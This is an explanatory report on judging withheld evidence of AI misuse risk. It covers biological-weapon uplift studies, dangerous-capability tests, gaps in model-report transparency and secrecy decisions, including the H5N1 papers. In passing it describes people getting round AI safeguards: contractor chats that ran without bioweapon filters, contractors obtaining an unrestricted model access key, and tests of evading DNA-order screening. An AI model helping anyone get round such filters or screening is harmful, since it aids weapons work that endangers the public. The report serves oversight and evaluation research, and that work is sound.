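# Weighing Evidence of AI Misuse Risk That Cannot Be Made Public

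## What is withheld, by whom and why

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI models to cause harm, above all by making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. The companies that build the models, government institutes and a few non-profit groups test how much a model could help someone do this, and they watch for people who try. Much of the resulting misuse evidence never becomes public, because the details an outsider would need to check a finding could also help someone cause the harm.

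Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of scientists using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In May 2026, for example, one of the company's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immune defences, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic named that virus, but across the five cases it withheld the institutions, the countries and the "specific biological agents or research techniques involved". It explained that these were working scientists, that it did not claim they meant harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

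The public cannot look up the grant, question the institute or read what the scientists typed. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, a much stronger claim than Anthropic had been willing to make. A scientist, judge or regulator who has to act on the finding cannot inspect the records that might show which description is nearer the truth. They must either rely on one company's reading of its own files or risk ignoring a real weapons programme.

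### Information hazards

Such details are usually withheld because they pose what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, such as a rumour that a safe medicine causes cancer.

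Some of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue need an adversary, such as a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. Others can arise without anyone intending harm. If cheap genetic tests told people their own health risks while privacy law kept the results from insurers, people at high risk would buy more insurance, premiums would rise, healthy people would drop out, and in an extreme case the insurance market would collapse.

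Misuse evidence is withheld mostly because adversaries could use any working technique it reveals. Anthropic's stated reason for hiding the scientists' identities instead concerns people who may have done nothing wrong, and it would hold even if every technique in the five cases were harmless.

Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even when the idea is already in print. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and experts who discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public shorten that search. Badly handled secrecy can have the same effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Announcing that a detail is too dangerous to print likewise tells readers where to look. Bostrom left open how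 such harms compare with the benefits of openness, so calling a detail an attention hazard does not settle whether it should stay secret.

### How testers measure misuse risk

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or harm-related task with a model than without it. As a harmless example, suppose twenty beginners try to mend a bicycle's gears using the internet, and another twenty try using the internet and a chatbot. If eight in the first group and fourteen in the second succeed, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 40% to 70%, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

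*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet access, and another group also had Claude, Anthropic's large language model (LLM), with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants using the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A 2024 pilot, in which people carried out basic laboratory protocols, showed no uplift, but it had only eight participants, and those with internet access alone did surprisingly well.

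Anthropic's 2026 report uses "uplift" more loosely, for the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives a real attacker. That setting has no control group, so the figure depends on an investigator's estimate of what the attacker would have managed alone.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks a model to solve problems from virology laboratories and compares its score with that of human experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that designs and runs biological tests of AI models, gave this test to OpenAI's latest flagship model and published the result in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on the questions it did not refuse, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%.

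For the most sensitive skills, testers often use a benign proxy task, a harmless task that needs similar abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of synthesising a pharmaceutical and culturing low-risk bacteria. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a more recent example, in which the testing firm Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of "three benign proxy organisms" in a simulated laboratory. Testers can say much more about experiments like these, but the results require an extra inference from the harmless organism to the dangerous one. The strength of that inference depends on how similar the two tasks are, and a full account of the similarity may itself be sensitive.

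Developers publish results of these kinds in a model report, which describes a new model's tests and risks. Many of them call it a system card or model card, and the developer largely decides what goes in. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed reports, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had useful details on chemical and biological testing that the other two lacked.

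### Who produces the evidence

Developers have the most evidence, since they can test their models without safeguards and investigate how people use them. They usually publish scores, some description of the tests and a verdict. Anthropic released the scores from its planning trials but not the plans. The amount of description varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of what companies disclose, records that Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help malicious actors carry out weapons attacks, without giving their method or scope. Readers therefore cannot tell how thorough the tests were.

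The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested models since November 2023. By the time it wrote *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 and, it said there, had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis, describes trends across models. One biological result, reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch with models as with the internet alone. The institute could hardly publish those protocols safely. It also withholds part of its approach, stating that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives".

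Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has published some of its work in detail. In an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, it reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

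CAISI then published less. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings, and asked for publication to resume, according to his office's press release (2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded an explanation in August. His letter also cites a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, so publication had not stopped entirely. But readers can learn little from findings about Chinese models about the American ones that CAISI has also tested. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report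 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Governments can withhold even the rules for testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit that sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

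Non-profit testers tend to publish the most about method. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio listed the variants it had tried, including one without biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. It also disclosed that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused 2.1% of requests on this test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio leaves out the sequences and the methods that worked, which a criminal would want. Its access, like that of other outside testers, depends on the developer's consent.

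### Four grounds for secrecy

People may withhold misuse evidence for any of four reasons, and it is easy to lump them together as safety concerns. Bengio and colleagues cover three of them in a box on why biological and chemical risks are hard to assess.

One reason for withholding evidence is information hazard, as defined earlier. If a study shows that a model solved a particular problem in making a pathogen, a full write-up would reveal the solution. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers report their biological and chemical results in varying detail, while others withhold them entirely because of their sensitivity.

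Some evidence may not exist at all, because nobody could lawfully produce it. Researchers who carry out or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws, or breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaties that ban those weapons. The risk is greatest in real-world uplift studies, where people would perform the steps themselves. These legal limits are a large part of why testers rely on benign proxy tasks, and there may be no real experiment behind a proxy result for a developer to disclose.

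Governments also classify relevant data, particularly data on how states themselves use AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. Classification is a legal status that a company cannot lift. It can cover the test as well as the intelligence behind it, since CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to ExecutiveGov.

Companies may also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets, which the boxed passage does not mention. A company may not want rivals to see how it trained a model, how its filters work or how it got the best performance out of a test. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes this as an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that another firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its competitive position. By his definition, a company could correctly call almost any trade secret an information hazard. From here on, if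 publication would reduce the developer's lead over its competitors and help no attacker, this report calls the reason for withholding commercial and does not call it an information hazard.

Testers also keep some material private to keep it out of training data, rather than to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can overstate ability when a model has seen the questions during training, because it can score well without having the skill. Turner describes a test called Bio-Probe, which OpenAI built from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Withholding answers like these makes the score more trustworthy, at least until the test is retired.

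A document may be withheld for several reasons, and the withholder may give only one. Anthropic explained its silence about the five cases by citing the scientists' safety. That reason clearly covers names and laboratories. It may also cover techniques, since a technique can identify a laboratory in a small field. But Anthropic could equally have withheld the techniques as an information hazard, and it did not say which reason it had in mind.

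### Alarming and reassuring claims

A developer who announces that a model is safe, like one who warns of a risk, is usually relying on tests that outsiders cannot inspect. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated its three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and said that none of them reached that level in AI self-improvement. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind either judgment on the models in the form OpenAI had them.

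Which missing details matter most depends on whether the score is low or high. With a low score, the most important is elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, because a low score can result from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding, extra software built around a model, to get stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. With a high score, a reader would want to know whether the questions had leaked into the training data, who was in the human comparison group, and how close the task came to real harm.

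In many of the best-known statements, companies claim neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Anthropic similarly said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would provide uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical education. Headline writers easily turn "could not rule out" into a finding of danger.

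Exact wording becomes important when readers cannot see the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluations had clearly shown its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, to be "well below the threshold" for meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This does not contradict the 2025 statement, which concerned people with basic training, because the 2026 claim concerns sophisticated users. Both may be right, but the results behind the 2026 reassurance need the same scrutiny as those behind the earlier alarm. Anthropic added that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

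Outside reviewers have sometimes found a company's reassurance inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. This claim concerned what the model might do in research, not misuse. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished Anthropic material. It concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support the claim.

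## Separating what a report shows from what it asks readers to trust

Unlike METR, most readers of a model report have only the published text. They can still work out how much of its conclusion rests on evidence they can examine and how much depends on trusting the developer.

### A procedure for reading a model report

1. Write the claim as one sentence that evidence could contradict. Name the model, the people it might help, the harm, and whether the safeguards are on.
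2. List the evidence that the developer offers for that sentence.
3. Mark each item as public and repeatable, described but not repeatable, or merely asserted.
4. Note which missing item could change the conclusion.

A result is public and repeatable if an outsider can get the same test and run it on the same model. Few results fully meet this standard. Anyone can ask a released model the published questions, but developers often test a version without safeguards, which they rarely share.

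A result is described but not repeatable if the developer explains the method and gives the outcome but withholds the questions, the participants' work or the model version. Readers cannot easily spot mistakes in such results. METR (2026) found that when Anthropic summarised a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, it counted one missing response as negative, an error that a reader with only the summary could hardly have caught.

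Anything else counts as asserted, like Meta's bare mention of weapons tests for Llama 4. An asserted finding may well be true, but anyone who believes it is relying on the developer's competence and honesty.

How much falls under each mark depends on which kinds of test a developer prefers. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the biological risk tests in three developers' model cards. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can score, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only results that outsiders could clearly interpret, since example questions usually exist. For the other tests, developers gave too little information to interpret the results.

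For example, OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 report on its o3 model that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". As a testable claim, this means that o3 cannot yet give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. SecureBio later ran one of them, its Virology Capabilities Test, on o3 itself, so at least the test's owner could repeat that result. OpenAI explained that it had rewritten the questions in another, the published multiple-choice test ProtocolQA, to require open answers.

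Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, pointed out how high the scores were. On one test, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not report the score at which it would have decided that o3 *could* help a novice, so a reader cannot tell why results this strong support "not yet".

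### The STREAM checklist

It is easier to notice a missing item with a list of what a full account would contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues supplied one for benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The name stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

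- Threat relevance: the danger the test bears on, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the worrying ability, and an example question with a response.
- Test construction, grading and scoring: the number and type of questions, where the marking scheme came from, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed.
- Model elicitation: the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, and the techniques testers used.
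- Model performance: typical and best scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance: how people did on the same test, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or else a different comparison and the reason for it.
- Results interpretation: the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would have falsified it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

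A developer partially satisfies a criterion by including every element on a minimum list, fully satisfies it by adding all or most of a longer list, and otherwise does not satisfy it. Scorers apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the sixth once to the whole report. If a developer leaves out a detail because it is sensitive, a statement from an independent body that has seen the detail can take its place.

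STREAM measures the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that it does not measure the quality of the tests or of the conclusions a developer draws from them. A company could score well by fully describing a worthless test, and a low score means that readers cannot judge the test, not that the test is bad. The first version also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, although some developers now rely heavily on both.

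### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored independently, and all three then met to settle differences. They gave the companies' safety teams a chance to object to the results and published their reasons for each mark. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledged that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

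No report did well. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any one test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also combined the best practice from all three reports. Of 23 criteria, at least one developer fully satisfied eight, and another eight were satisfied only partially. No developer satisfied the other seven, even partially. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies were not trying to meet it. Some rival companies had published too little to score.

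In two cases, filling a gap changed the picture. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which told readers that it was better than its predecessors and little else. When the scorers added published results for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder format than the model, which flatters the model.)

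The o3 report had the opposite problem, because its comparison hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format, which it published only after OpenAI's report, requires the model to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

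For Claude 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not publish an example question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One example with the dangerous parts removed would have helped a good deal and compromised very little of the test. OpenAI had already published a redacted example of this kind.

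### Which result would count as dangerous?

Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a stronger charge than incomplete reporting, arguing that the companies' published results mostly do not support their claims of safety, above all because the companies do not explain how the results lead to those claims or what result would change their minds.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" on the way to a weapon. It published six multiple-choice results in support. A reader could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger than one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern and repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and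 still be dangerous. Anthropic mentioned "thresholds" for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what crossing one meant.

The cyber claims had the same problem. OpenAI said its models were not dangerous because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden code to find. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of the challenges, and OpenAI did not explain how much success would be sufficient. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Google DeepMind's cyber scores looked low enough to suggest safety, though that company had not stated a threshold either.

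The other half of the critique concerned elicitation. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with more effort, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic had cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman called such examples cherry-picked, since public information does not permit a systematic analysis. They show how large the error can be, but not how common it is.

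A developer might reply that no single score marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, because making a weapon takes many steps. If a company fixed a threshold in advance, its model might cross it for a trivial reason, and the company would then have to move it. The blogger thezvi predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a leading company whose model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless would change the threshold or find some way to ignore it.

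The reply is a good argument against a rigid formula, but Stein-Perlman was asking for less. A company that has reached a verdict ought to be able to describe findings that would have led it to the opposite one, even if they involve several tests and some judgement. If a developer doesn't state what result would change its verdict, it can also reinterpret a test without telling readers. With Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but with Claude 4 it simply reported that its models were below the threshold.

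### How far the 2026 reports answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, answers part of the criticism. It defines two levels of ability. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model at CB-2 can replace the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main obstacle to developing *new* ones.

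For tests relevant to CB-1, Anthropic now gives the scores it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long-form virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Readers can see at once which results count against the model. Anthropic concludes that the model's abilities may cross the CB-1 threshold and applies strong safeguards on that assumption. It also says that it increasingly doubts the DNA test is a meaningful proxy and plans to drop it.

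The reassuring half of the verdict, that Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2, is much harder to check because it depends largely on expert ratings. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning rare insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The experts disagreed so widely that the result depends a good deal on whom Anthropic asked. No expert has yet given any model a 4, so a reader can guess that a few 4s would matter. But in its summary of the verdict, Anthropic lists the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement and weak new ideas, without giving a rating that would have reversed the decision.

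One exercise points the other way. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge. Replacing scarce specialists is close to what CB-2 describes, although planning a crop defence differs from developing a weapon.

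The definition of CB-2 has also changed. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". According to thezvi, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. "Below the threshold" therefore means something different in September than it did in February, so the first step of the procedure should include the definition in force at the time.

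The 2026 reports mostly shift the problem from capability tests to safeguards. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 ability, and OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biology, so neither needs a low score to justify release. Their safety claims rest on filters, access rules and monitoring, which readers can learn less about than they can about a benchmark. Where the companies still argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the tests are becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that, for an unreleased model, its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer capture increases in capability.

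### A worked example

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and periodic Risk Reports that assess all its models and safeguards together. The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as low but not negligible.

"Low" is too vague to test. For known weapons, a sentence that evidence could contradict is "With the safeguards in place on 15 July 2026, people with basic technical training are unlikely to get enough help from Anthropic's models to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage." For new weapons, Anthropic offered numbers. thezvi went through the evidence section by section, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concentrated on a failure of the filters. Sorted by the procedure,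 the main items look like this:

| Evidence | Mark | Missing item |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assumes its strongest models could help with known weapons | Asserted, as a precaution | Little, since the assumption already counts against the models |
| Filters block dangerous biology requests | Partly public: anyone can see what a released model refuses | How often skilled attackers get through, and for how long |
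| UK AISI finds new ways past the filters much better than Anthropic's other searches do | Described | How many ways past remain unfound |
| About 133 million exchanges with contract workers ran without the filters | Described | What the workers asked, and whether other gaps exist |
| Some contractors obtained unrestricted access to a strong model, and Anthropic judged the risk low | Asserted, after a review of the logs | How the reviewers would have recognised disguised weapons work |
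| The chance of a catastrophe from a new weapon is at most about 1 in 50 per decade | Arithmetic repeatable, inputs asserted | How many groups might try, and how much AI raises their odds |

The last row is the easiest to check. thezvi reports that Anthropic put the chance that any one group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. For each group, multiplying the high ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000. The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, ten times higher at both ends, which is what you would expect from about ten such groups.

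Once the calculation is laid out, readers can see which inputs are doubtful. thezvi objected that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides, which is the point in dispute, and thought the estimate for use was far too low. If there were twice as many groups and each were twice as likely to succeed, the high end would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 12. People outside the company can check this without secret material, although the inputs remain judgements.

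The log review is harder to weigh. Contractors had found a way to get an access key that allowed unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the records and judged the risk to be low. But in explaining its biology safeguards, Anthropic has warned that sophisticated actors are good at "making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits". A clean review is therefore stronger evidence against careless misuse than against skilled misuse. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that use for biological weapons was unlikely, and worried more that someone had used the access to train a rival model.

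The filter failure matters most because the verdict on known weapons depends on safeguards working. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover conversations that outside workers held with its models to provide feedback, because that traffic was labeled "internal use." Roughly 50,000 people took part in these conversations. Presumably most had no interest in weapons, and Anthropic's main worry was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

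In February 2026, while the filters were still off for those workers, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low". It has since retroactively changed that rating to "low", which rud.is (2026), in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, called a "quiet retroactive downgrade". No outsider could have found the error by rerunning a benchmark or checking a sum, and the public knows of it only because Anthropic disclosed it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the authority to request an external review of a Risk Report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report.

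## Judging whether secrecy is justified and no wider than necessary

Reed and colleagues faulted Anthropic for not publishing even one redacted example of its private questions about biological weapons. In many disputes over withheld evidence, as in this one, both sides agree that something should stay secret but disagree about how much. Readers who cannot see the material can still test the decision to withhold it, because whether that decision is justified depends in large part on facts outside the material.

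### Five questions to ask about a redaction

1. Could the people who might misuse the information already get it?
2. Would publication help attackers more than defenders?
3. Does the danger expire?
4. Could the author withhold less?
5. Does the stated reason hide a commercial one?

A fair judgment of availability compares the withheld material with what a capable attacker can already do. Public material may still be worth withholding if someone has done the hard work of collecting and sorting it, but the case for secrecy is weaker, and the withholder should be able to explain what the collection adds.

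Whether publication favours defenders depends a good deal on who they are. If six companies can fix a problem, the discoverer can warn them privately without telling anyone else. But when the defenders are health workers in dozens of countries, private warnings reach too few of them, so keeping the information from attackers also keeps it from most defenders.

A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once its maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair, but a working method for making a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it has spread. A trick for getting past an AI model's filters is like the software flaw if the company runs the model on its own servers, but not if people have downloaded the model, because the company can't update their copies. Secrecy about something repairable should have an end date, or at least a condition for ending it.

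Authors can often withhold less by deciding separately whether each part of a finding needs to be secret. For example, a developer could report that 40 people took part in a trial, and that those using the model succeeded twice as often as the rest, without revealing anything about the participants' methods. A hazardous method is a reason to withhold the method, but not the sample size.

Whom an access rule excludes can suggest a commercial reason for it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, Carter and Butchello (2026) describe the rules for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure. Anyone can use a version online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download it. A biologist at a drug company is presumably no more likely to build a weapon than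 one at a university, so the rule makes more sense as protection for a product. However, Carter and Butchello note that companies making such decisions often consider misuse as well.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Governments, journals and scientists have fought over most of these questions before, in the unusually well-documented case of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to study whether the virus could evolve to spread from person to person. Both teams made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in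 Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. According to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members on 12 October, with orders to destroy them after review. The full board then argued over them for more than five weeks. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the methods and data, and that only approved scientists and health officials receive the removed material.

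The board had never recommended a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction as a "slippery slope", but then decided that the work was too easy to repeat and that the board should not "put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that publication was irreversible.

The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the advice in December, but it had no system for sharing the removed parts with the right people. "The government hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it," said Paul Keim, the board's acting chair. The researchers and the people who would not get the data hated it too. Thirty-nine influenza researchers began a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment on 20 January 2012, according to The Scientist's *Extended H5N1 Moratorium*.

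#### Why the board reversed

In February the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work, including unpublished data. They explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some readers of the manuscripts had not understood. The attendees, mostly academic flu researchers, recommended full publication. Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March.

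NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) applied a test that favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The board's members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which used a less harmful virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The majority judged that Fouchier's data were not "immediately enabling", because the viruses he described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought the findings could help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding health information, and would cooperate less. They still asked for scientific clarifications, but warned against adding any information to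 the paper that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

The six dissenters found the same manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the altered viruses were as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted that defenders could use the data soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

New facts were only part of the reason for the reversal. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective release quickly. According to NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), the organisers had needed American and Dutch export licences before the board's foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies. With redaction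 ruled out, the members could vote only for full publication or none. The 12 votes are therefore weak evidence that the redaction had been unjustified, and Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

The reassurance also rested partly on evidence that was not public. The board heard a classified security briefing, and NIH described some of the other evidence as "highly pertinent but as yet unpublished epidemiologic data". In April 2012, an outsider was no better able to check the case for publication than the earlier case against it.

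#### Who objected

David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had not had enough time to assess new data that no peer reviewer had seen. Osterholm went further in a letter that soon leaked, accusing NIH officials of planning a "one-sided" meeting, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) from CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. Osterholm called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a finding not in his manuscript, which Osterholm thought would raise the same problem again.

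CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson of NIH answered the charge point by point. She said that members had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and that she could find no comment on it from Osterholm. She also said many members had told her the briefing was "thorough and helpful". She could not discuss its contents, so the public was left with two opposite descriptions of the briefing.

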